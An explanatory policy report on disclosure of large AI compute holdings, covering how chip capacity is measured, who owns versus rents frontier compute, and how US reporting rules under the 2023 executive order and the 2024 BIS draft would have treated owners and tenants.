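# Disclosure of large compute holdings, and how rented and shared capacity should be counted

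## What is a large compute holding, and what would notice of one show?

Companies train and run modern AI models on thousands of specialised chips at a time. A compute holding is a stock of those chips, or a right to use them. Under a notice regime, anyone whose holding passes a set size has to report it, to a government or to the public, but needs no permission to have it. Securities law treats large shareholders in much the same way. In Australia, an investor with 5% of the votes in a listed company must give notice of the stake. It is harder to say who holds a set of chips, because the firms that build the leading models rent much of the hardware they use. Rented chips have an owner, an operator, a customer who pays for access, and sometimes a separate end user whose work runs on them, so a rule for "holders" has to specify which of these it means.

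### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions in parallel, the operations that make up most of the work of training or running a neural network. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed for computer graphics; others are custom designs for AI work. The common yardstick is the H100, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. Nvidia's product page lists 80 gigabytes of memory, a power draw of up to 700 watts, and machines that hold four or eight H100s.

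The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split the work among many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Inside a machine, H100s do this over a dedicated link at 900 gigabytes a second, seven times the speed of the standard connection. NVIDIA (2022) described switches that extend this link to 256 chips; larger groups rely on slower networks between machines. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task. An owner could hold ten thousand chips without having a cluster if the chips were scattered over a thousand offices.

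Big clusters are hard to overlook. A hundred thousand H100s can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists this detectability as one of three properties that make computing hardware easier to govern than data or algorithms. The other two are that governments can keep people from getting advanced chips and that the work chips do can be counted.

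### Capacity and cumulative use

The word "compute" covers two different quantities, and rules on one miss things that rules on the other would catch. Capacity is the number of operations a set of chips can do each second. Cumulative use is the total number of operations somebody has done over a period, for example in training one model. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare cumulative use to the distance a car has travelled. On the same comparison, capacity is the car's top speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOP/s (often written FLOPS) means floating-point operations per second, while FLOP means a number of operations.

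An H100 chip does at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 8.5 × 10^19 a day. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Reaching that figure takes about 117,000 chip-days at full speed, so a developer with 1,000 H100s would need 117 days and one with 10,000 would need 12. Real training runs fall well short of full speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If chips ran at an illustrative 40% of peak, the two developers would need about 290 days and 29 days. A rule about cumulative use would treat both developers alike, while a rule about capacity with a threshold of 5,000 chips would cover only the one with 10,000.

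One can also combine the two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at the same 40% utilization would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, close to the European threshold.

### Units, and how much depends on them

The figure of 989 trillion is half the 1,979 trillion that Nvidia's product page gives for the same chip and the same 16-bit numbers. The higher figure is starred, and NVIDIA (2024) explains in a datasheet footnote that starred figures are "with sparsity" and that the chip does half as much without it. Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros if a developer arranges them in a regular pattern in the model. The 989 trillion figure is the dense one, which excludes this shortcut. The 2022 design account gives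 both figures in rounded, preliminary form, as 1,000 trillion and 2,000 trillion.

Bit length matters just as much. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and an H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Suppose a rule applies to any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, the figure in a 2023 American executive order that has since lapsed. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach that threshold in dense 16-bit operations, about 50,500 in dense 8-bit operations, and about 25,300 in 8-bit operations with sparsity. A company with 40,000 H100s would therefore be covered only if the rule counted sparse 8-bit operations, a detail the drafters may not have thought to specify.

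American export rules largely avoid the bit-length problem by using a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and using 8-bit operations (1,979 × 8) gives about the same figure. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses 4,800 TPP as a threshold for single chips, and the H100 scores more than three times that. Its predecessor, the A100, does 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, just above the threshold.

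Buyers can get around a per-chip limit by buying many smaller chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added a test of "performance density" in 2023 to stop this. Measuring a data centre is simpler, because the total processing performance (TPP) of all its chips can be added together. A newer American rule, of November 2026, sets a threshold of 12 million TPP in aggregate, equivalent to 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of about 750. A capacity of 10^20 dense 16-bit operations a second is 1.6 billion TPP, so the word "large" has covered holdings that differ in size by a factor of more than 130.

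Analysts who want a number that people can picture use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one H100. An A100 is about 0.32 H100e, so 100,000 A100s count as roughly 32,000 H100e. Analysts still have to say which H100 they mean, since Nvidia sells a version that performs about 835 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, some 16% fewer than the standard one. Both units leave out memory and networking. The newer H200 counts the same as the H100 because it has the same peak speed, even though its larger, faster memory helps a good deal in running large models.

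### Seven ways of having compute

A company can use 10,000 chips without buying any. The table lists the usual arrangements, starting with the one in which the user is closest to the hardware.

| Arrangement | Who has title to the chips | Who runs them | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips, own building | The user | The user | Full control, down to the power supply and the doors |
| Colocation | The user | The user | Space, power and cooling for chips the user brings |
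| Leasing whole machines | A lessor | Usually the user | Entire machines for the length of the lease |
| Reserved cloud capacity | The cloud provider, or its own lessor | The provider | An agreed number of chips for a fixed term |
| On-demand capacity | The cloud provider, or its own lessor | The provider | Chips by the hour or minute, if any are free |
| Share of a common cluster | A university, a state or a consortium | The cluster's staff | A place in the queue, or an allotment of chip-hours |
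| A model's output | The model's developer, or its provider | The developer or its provider | Answers from a model, and no say in what else the chips do |

In the first six arrangements, a user with a big enough share can decide to train a new model. A buyer of output generally can't, though the distinction is somewhat less clear for services that adjust an existing model to a customer's data. So one could reasonably argue that output is not a holding.

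On-demand capacity is the difficult kind to cover in a notice rule. In *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, the cloud company Spheron advertises H100s billed by the minute with no contract. A customer who found a provider with enough free chips could rent 20,000 H100s for a month and return them before the year ends. That customer would hold nothing on the last day of the year, but might have done 2 × 10^25 operations. Rentals can also be smaller than one chip, because Nvidia lets an operator split a single H100 into as many as seven separate instances and give each to a different user.

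Several rows of the table can also apply to the same cluster. An investment company can buy the chips and lease them to a cloud provider, which puts them in a landlord's building and reserves them all for an AI developer, which sells answers to millions of people. Four businesses then have some claim to "hold" the cluster, if one counts the landlord. If all four report it and nobody reconciles the reports, a government will count one cluster as four.

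### Notice, licence, customer checks and registers

Notice is one of four kinds of rule that give a government information about chips, and proposals often run them together.

In a notice, the holder reports how much compute it has, and usually where that compute is and how long it has been held. The government learns of lawful holdings it had no other reason to look into, but not of holdings that are below the threshold or go unreported. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

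A licence is permission that an applicant must get before acting. Under the American rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Applicants for advanced AI chips must submit a purchase order and the total TPP, according to the copy of the export regulations at CustomsMobile, so officials learn quite a lot early on. But they see only the transactions that need a licence, and an American company that buys chips for use at home doesn't have to apply for one. An approved application also doesn't show where the chips are two years later. Ansari observes that export controls depend on being able to verify end use after the sale, but don't themselves provide a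 way to do it.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require the provider to establish who its customers are, who owns or controls them and, in some versions, what they want the chips for. Of the four rules, only this one is aimed squarely at the renter, though the information may stay in the provider's files. The November 2026 rule works largely this way, as BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers. Ansari points to two gaps. A company with chips on its own premises has no provider to check it, and a customer can split its work among several providers so that it looks like a small client to each. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That would help with use that builds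 up slowly at one provider, but not with work split among several unless they pooled their records.

A chip register records each chip's serial number, owner and address, with a new entry at each sale. An inspector could use a well-kept register to find that 500 chips are missing from a building, but not to find out who had rented them the previous week.

Governments can combine a notice with elements of a register. For example, according to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use.

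### What notice is for

The most ambitious purpose of notice is early warning. If officials know who has enough capacity to train a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of what AI can do, they can ask questions before the model exists. Pistillo and colleagues argue for treating a threshold on training operations as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and notice of capacity would apply that filter before training starts. The amount of warning depends on when the notice comes. At 40% of peak performance, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so an annual return could easily arrive after the model. The set of holders with enough capacity also changes. Ansari puts the doubling time of training compute for frontier systems at about six months, and at that pace a holding just large enough for a frontier training run this year has a quarter of the capacity needed a year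 later.

A stronger argument for notice is that it can help in checking other rules. Baker and colleagues divide the work of verifying any AI agreement into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the parties claim. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, by accounting for the known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden ones. Notices supply the list of known data centres. They also limit how much computing a developer can plausibly claim to have done on the chips it reported. Running at full capacity for a year, 10,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10^26 dense 16-bit operations, or 6 × 10^26 in 8-bit. If a developer reports those chips and then announces a model trained within the year on 10^27 operations, it has left something out of one of the two statements. Notices do very little to expose hidden data centres, because anyone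 building one in secret will not report it.

The third purpose is simpler and has more to do with statistics than safety. A government that plans electricity supply, or wants to know how much AI work its own industry could do in an emergency, needs to know how many chips are in the country and where. Fairly rough notices would be enough for this, but they would need to count each chip once, in the place where it sits. Early warning instead requires counting all the chips a single developer can bring together, wherever they are and whoever owns them, so a form that serves one purpose may be nearly useless for the other.

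For all three purposes, a holding shows what somebody could do but not what they are doing. A notice of 10,000 H100s would read the same whether the chips were training a new model, answering questions for users of an old one, simulating the climate or standing idle, so finding out which takes other evidence. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against a user who disguises the work. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

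Notice can show the most compute a developer could use, but only if it covers everything the developer has access to. A developer that owns 10,000 chips and rents another 50,000, but reports only the chips it owns, has disclosed a sixth of its capacity.

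## Who owns frontier compute, and who uses it?

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. At the end of 2025 they had access to a combined total of about 2.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e), nearly all owned by cloud companies, according to median estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates owners and users separately, so its data show roughly what a register of each would contain. OpenAI would have ranked first in a register of users, but a register of owners would have listed almost nothing under either developer.

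### The owners

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, the American companies known as hyperscalers, own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone has around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the chips it designs for itself. The other four rely mostly on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

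Epoch AI has published two estimates of the five companies' share. An earlier edition put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, and a later one put it at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63%. A correction probably explains most of the difference. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, and so had counted about 1 million H100e twice. A holding of 14.2 million H100e is 71% of a world total of 20 million but only 68% of 21 million. The dates don't fit perfectly, since the launch announcement of 6 April already gave the higher figure, and Epoch AI doesn't draw the connection itself.

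Epoch AI gets these numbers by dividing the chipmakers' sales among the buyers. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, which limits what they can have bought in total. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split that half between companies, then checks the results against each company's capital spending. The analysts' figure of 11% for Meta, for example, implied that Nvidia's share of Meta's spending fell in 2025, during a building boom. That looked wrong, so the researchers raised the figure to about 13%.

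Epoch AI does not use a strict legal definition of ownership. It credits a technology company with chips that outside investors may partly own through a joint venture, and always credits rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them. Owners other than the listed hyperscalers and Chinese buyers hold about a quarter of the world's capacity. Much of that probably belongs to "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, of which CoreWeave is the largest.

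### The users

The user estimates were published in September 2026 and describe December 2025. They cover chips for research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer queries). A chip counts if it was available to the developer, even if it was sometimes idle.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Who owned most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
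| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The developer itself, then xAI, now part of SpaceX |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but some of those chips were not yet fully installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers therefore had between 38% and about half of the running total. The rest presumably went to lesser-known developers, people running freely downloadable models, and systems that choose advertisements and videos, though nobody has published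 a full breakdown.

Google is the clearest example of how much the two registers would differ. Its 5 million H100e is nearly three times OpenAI's 1.7 million, but the median estimate of the compute available to DeepMind is slightly below OpenAI's, and the two intervals overlap so much that either lab could have had more. Google's 5 million includes chips not yet switched on, chips that run its search and advertising business, and chips that it rents to other companies, such as Anthropic.

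### From gigawatts to chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time. By its account, the electrical power available to it tripled from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) to 0.6 GW during 2024, then tripled again to reach 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips.

The first step is to decide whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure covers only computing equipment or the whole data centre, including cooling. The model assigns a 90% probability to computing equipment alone. If the figure covers the whole data centre, the computers' share was 1.9 GW divided by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7.

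A standard server draws 1,275 watts for each H100 in it, and other computing equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts per chip. If OpenAI had used only H100s, 1.9 GW would have run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 does 2.53 times the work of an H100 for about 2,090 watts, so 1.9 GW of GB200s would provide 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

The answer therefore depends on the mix of old and new chips, which OpenAI hasn't published. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier, which allows time for installation. This assumption gives the median of 1.74 million.

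OpenAI's spending provides a check on the power-based estimate. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough at the going rental prices to rent about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year, which is very close to the power-based figure. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, almost a third higher than the power method's 384,000, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

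Anthropic has published no such power figures. The estimate for it starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI is a rival and was courting investors, so its figure may be unreliable, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure than the memo's. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while the memo implies it had about three-quarters as much power. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could each explain some of the gap. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic provides a rough minimum. It held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was also renting a good deal of capacity elsewhere.

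SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at two campuses near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has said how many it put there. Satellite images help date the later phases. Even so, the median is 635,000 H100e in the documentation and 615,000 in the launch announcement. The documentation's model gives a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running in December.

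DeepMind and Meta present a different difficulty, because outsiders know roughly how many chips the parent companies own but not how they divide them up. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes some of DeepMind's work, since businesses buy access to its Gemini models through Google's cloud, and the other half includes much work unrelated to DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. Together these shares make up 46% of the 3.4 million H100e that Google had running, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

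Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, shared between Meta Superintelligence Labs and the systems that pick posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. The model assigns about half to the lab, with a range of roughly 33% to 80%, and adds a little for rented chips. Epoch AI calls that range "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". The top of the model's interval is 2.7 times the bottom for Meta and 2.5 times for DeepMind, but 1.3 times for SpaceXAI.

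A perfect register of owners would narrow the two wide intervals only a little, because it wouldn't show how the chips are used. When Google moves a cluster from advertising to Gemini, the register stays the same because the chips' owner and location haven't changed.

### Who rents from whom

Rental deals have grown much larger in 2026, and some companies now both rent out compute and rent it from others. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (about 280,000 H100e), and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October. Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company, also rents compute to Anthropic. By the middle of the year, SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of that remained for SpaceX's own AI lab. A register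 of owners would have listed the full 1.4 million under SpaceX both before and after the Anthropic deal.

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale reveals an unusual amount about its side of these contracts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* lists its commitments to several suppliers, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives the term of the SpaceX agreements. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, adds a deal with Nscale, one of the neoclouds. The table lists these alongside some of OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's contracts.

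| Supplier | Customer | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | $121.3 billion | The Indian Express |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | UA.News |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $110 billion | The Indian Express |
| Fluidstack | Anthropic | $50 billion | The Indian Express |
| Nscale | Anthropic | $45 billion over six years, for 460 megawatts (MW) | Kobie |
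| Microsoft | Anthropic | $44.9 billion | The Indian Express |
| Lambda | Anthropic | $41.3 billion | The Indian Express |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | $22 billion, signed in 2025 | Epoch AI |
| CoreWeave | Meta | $14.2 billion, to the end of 2031 | Epoch AI |
| Google | Meta | $10 billion over six years | Epoch AI |
| SpaceX | Google | $920 million a month from October 2026 | Epoch AI |

Microsoft also supplies chips it doesn't own, by renting capacity from neoclouds and, as Epoch AI notes, renting it out again to its own customers. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. OpenAI rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave, so its work could run on CoreWeave chips under a direct contract or through Microsoft. A government that collected only Microsoft's customer list would miss OpenAI's direct contract with CoreWeave, and one that collected only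 CoreWeave's might see Microsoft listed as the customer for chips that OpenAI was using.

Anthropic is also acquiring compute more directly. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, partners supply the land and power and operate the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News puts the payments under one five-year lease at $125.2 billion. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has also started buying chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company intends to set up its own data centres. Within a year or two, a register of owners could list some of Anthropic's capacity under its own name, some under a leasing company's, and most still under the cloud providers'.

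### Models that a cloud runs for its own customers

Businesses can buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model, from Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the same three companies also sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in a similar way. The chips used for these services run the developer's model for the cloud company's customers, and the developer may be unable to switch them to research.

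Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting when deciding which chips to count for each company. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on other companies' clouds and books all the revenue, so its total of 1.19 million H100e includes them. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models and paid for none of the chips that ran them, so its total of 1.74 million H100e probably excludes those chips.

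The researchers estimate that counting the chips cloud partners use to run a developer's models for customers raises the developer's total by around 10% to 25%. The lower figure is based on Anthropic's payments to its cloud partners, which reportedly came to $360 million in 2025. If the clouds keep 20% to 40% of what they sell, their sales were roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so the chips behind those sales were only about a tenth of its total. For OpenAI, Microsoft's chips might add as much as 25%, and the earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the maximum at 50%.

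Counting the two developers' cloud-run chips differently makes their totals look closer than they would under a single rule. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute on the published medians. The ratio is about 1.6 if those chips are excluded from both totals, and about 1.8 if they are included in both, at 25% for OpenAI. OpenAI leads in each case, but a developer could meet a disclosure threshold under one rule and fall below it under another. The accounting can also change when the use of the chips does not. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts, so there is even less accounting basis for counting those chips as OpenAI's.

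### What outsiders can work out already

Anyone willing to compile the figures can name the main owners, rank them roughly, and estimate the independent developers' totals to within a factor of about two. There have been few chances to test the intervals around these estimates, so it is less clear how far to trust them.

Until March 2026, Epoch AI estimated from the size of Amazon's data centres that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. After Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI (2026) cut the figure to about 1.4 million. The old estimate had overstated capacity by some 700,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Estimates of who holds Amazon's chips are presumably better now, but only because Amazon chose to disclose its volumes.

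The most useful figures come from companies that had their own reasons to release them, often to impress or satisfy investors. But investors ask about money, and spending is hard to convert into numbers of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* points out that Anthropic's prospectus gives spending in detail but no gigawatts and no split by type of chip. The money is also hard to add up. The grand total was blacked out when the filing came out on 26 October, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, which relays outside estimates of at least $518 billion and up to $807 billion. The Indian Express later reported $895.4 billion. These totals cover different periods and kinds of commitment, so they can't really be compared.

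Leaked power figures are more informative. Two people who knew Anthropic's plans told reporters that the company would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026. If all of that power feeds computing equipment, and Anthropic gets as much computing power per megawatt as Epoch's model assumes for 2025, it would have about 3 million H100e, roughly two and a half times the total a year earlier. Newer chips would raise the figure.

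Outsiders' estimates also arrive late. Those for December 2025 appeared in September 2026, and in between Anthropic took over Colossus 1, which alone added nearly a quarter to the company's December total. Satellite images are more current, but they don't identify a building's tenants. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a large cluster's location doesn't necessarily reveal who uses it, because many clusters are available remotely through the cloud. Epoch's figures omit Chinese companies' rentals abroad for that reason.

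Smaller holders barely appear in public estimates. OpenAI rounds its published power to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true figure could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. Fifty megawatts can run about 34,000 H100s, or 45 times the threshold in the American rule of November 2026. An unknown developer could rent that many chips from two or three neoclouds, and the public estimates would include them only under "Other".

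## What have governments required holders of large clusters to report?

From October 2023 to January 2025, a presidential order directed the American government to find out the location and computing power of the country's largest AI clusters. It led to one compulsory survey and two draft rules, neither of which was final when President Trump revoked the order. The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require reporting on models, not chips. The American drafts matter mainly for how they describe holding a cluster, and their wording fits owners much better than renters.

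### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the order, companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" were to report the existence and location of each cluster and the total computing power available in it (Federal Register, 2023). A separate clause applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons.

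The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose both duties, and it also had to set the technical thresholds. Until it did, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits a second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The connection had to be "transitive", meaning that a chain of fast links joined any machine to any other. For models, the interim threshold was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

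The single-building test would have been easy to get around. An owner with two neighbouring data centres, each holding a cluster at 60% of the limit, would not have had to report either one, however fast the cable between them.

BIS, the export-control agency, also surveys American industry. It sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS says it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. A company with a very large cluster but no such plans might not have received it, although the law firm WSGR describes the respondents as major AI developers and compute providers.

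### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

The order also sought reports from computing providers, though only about foreign customers. It directed Commerce to propose rules for American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", which is rented computing power on which customers run their own software. If a foreign person paid such a company for a training run on a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks, the company would have to report the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Foreign resellers of American capacity would report their own customers to the American provider, which would pass the reports on to the government. Commerce published its proposal in January 2024.

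Resellers would also have had to verify who their foreign customers were. The order's minimum record included the customer's name and address, means and source of payment, contact details, and the IP addresses the customer logged in from. The checks would also have covered anyone to whom those customers rented out the capacity.

Under the order's interim test, a run was reportable only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition above. If a foreign customer rented a cluster 10% below the limit, a run of that size would go unreported, though at 40% of peak speed it would take only about three days longer than on a cluster at the limit. Commerce had the power to change the test.

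This part of the order did not cover American customers, so if an American developer rented 100,000 chips from an American cloud company, neither would have had to report anything under it.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS turned the order's remaining reporting clauses into a draft regulation, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September 2024. The draft kept the threshold of 10^20 operations a second but changed most of the terms around it.

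| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network between machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Place | A single data centre | No such limit |
| Theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one, or planning to within six months |

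Without the single-building test, two linked sites could count as one cluster. A company might still have argued that the draft's phrase "data center networking" means the network inside a building. The speed test was also unclear, because neither text specifies whether the figure applies to a cable, a chip or a machine. A machine with eight 200-gigabit links passes the 300-gigabit test only if one adds the links together.

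Excluding sparsity removed one source of doubt about the threshold, but the draft did not specify the bit length, so the number of H100s needed to reach the limit could still have varied by a factor of two. Counting 8-bit operations seems the more natural reading, since the test refers to a theoretical maximum. BIS did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as chipmakers already do. Counting it as one would have doubled the number of chips a company could have before reporting.

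Companies would have emailed their notices on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice would have had to include everything planned for the next six months, so the one due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. A company that planned its purchases well in advance would have given between three and six months' warning. But if a company agreed a deal on 20 April and had the cluster by 10 July, BIS would have first heard of it on 15 July. That could easily happen when existing capacity changes hands.

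The email needed only to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit if its answers were incomplete, and seven days to respond to any requests for clarification.

The order had called for each cluster's location and computing power to be reported, but the draft left both out of the topics that BIS's questions had to cover. Those topics were training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the results of safety tests, and other information about safety or national security. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have added questions, but the required topics were almost entirely about models, even for a cloud company with a vast cluster and no models of its own.

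It is also unclear whether the proposed rule would have produced a list of clusters or only a list of changes. As worded, the regulation covers acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, but not continuing to hold one or selling it. A company that bought a cluster and kept it would report the purchase, confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, and then stop filing while it still had the cluster. BIS's explanatory text instead suggests a list of clusters, because it applies the duty to those who "possess" clusters and has them file for as long as they meet the requirements.

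The duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Read literally, it excluded subsidiaries incorporated abroad and foreign companies that owned clusters in the United States.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected reporting to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The estimate of the number of companies is odd for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. Either BIS had learned little about clusters from the survey, or it preferred not to publish what it had learned.

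At least one cluster holder would now exceed the threshold. Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100 equivalents, is at 2.8 times the threshold in dense 16-bit operations if its chips form one network.

BIS justified collecting this information on grounds of military supply. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that the armed forces would come to depend on products that use AI, so the government needed to know which companies had models or the hardware to develop them, and whether those models were safe and secure. The Act bars publication of the companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so the public would have learned nothing directly from the notices.

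### Would a tenant have had to report?

If the 2024 draft had been in force when Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, SpaceX clearly would have had to report, because it had acquired and developed the cluster. Whether Anthropic would also have had to report depends on whether renting a cluster counts as "possession".

In the draft, BIS defined "company", "training" and "knowledge", though the operative paragraphs never use "knowledge", but it did not define "acquire" or "possess". In ordinary legal usage, possession means physical control, with or without ownership. That settles the two simplest cases, since a developer that puts its own chips in a rented hall possesses them and the landlord does not.

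Shipping law has a distinction that helps with the harder cases. Under a bareboat charter, the customer crews the ship and has possession of it. Under a time charter, the customer decides where the ship goes, but the owner crews it and keeps possession. A developer that leases whole machines and runs them itself resembles a bareboat charterer, so it would probably have had to report. A developer that reserves cloud capacity is more like a time charterer, even if it has reserved every chip in the building for five years. On this reading, Anthropic would not have had to report Colossus 1, assuming that SpaceX's staff still run the machines.

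The other two verbs might have covered some tenants. A customer that commissions a cluster to its own specifications could be said to "develop" it, which is at least arguable for the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. Signing a long reservation could also be called "acquiring" a cluster, but that is a very strained reading, because the customer acquires a service.

Lawyers who summarised the draft for their clients seem to have had providers and owners in mind. WSGR described it as a requirement for large AI developers and for cloud companies that supply them. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) refers to "AI developers and hardware providers", and Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024) to "developers and owners". The title of the government's announcement, which WSGR cites, also mentions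 frontier developers and compute providers. None of these descriptions excludes tenants, but a general counsel at a company that rents its chips could have read all four and concluded that the cluster clause did not apply to the company.

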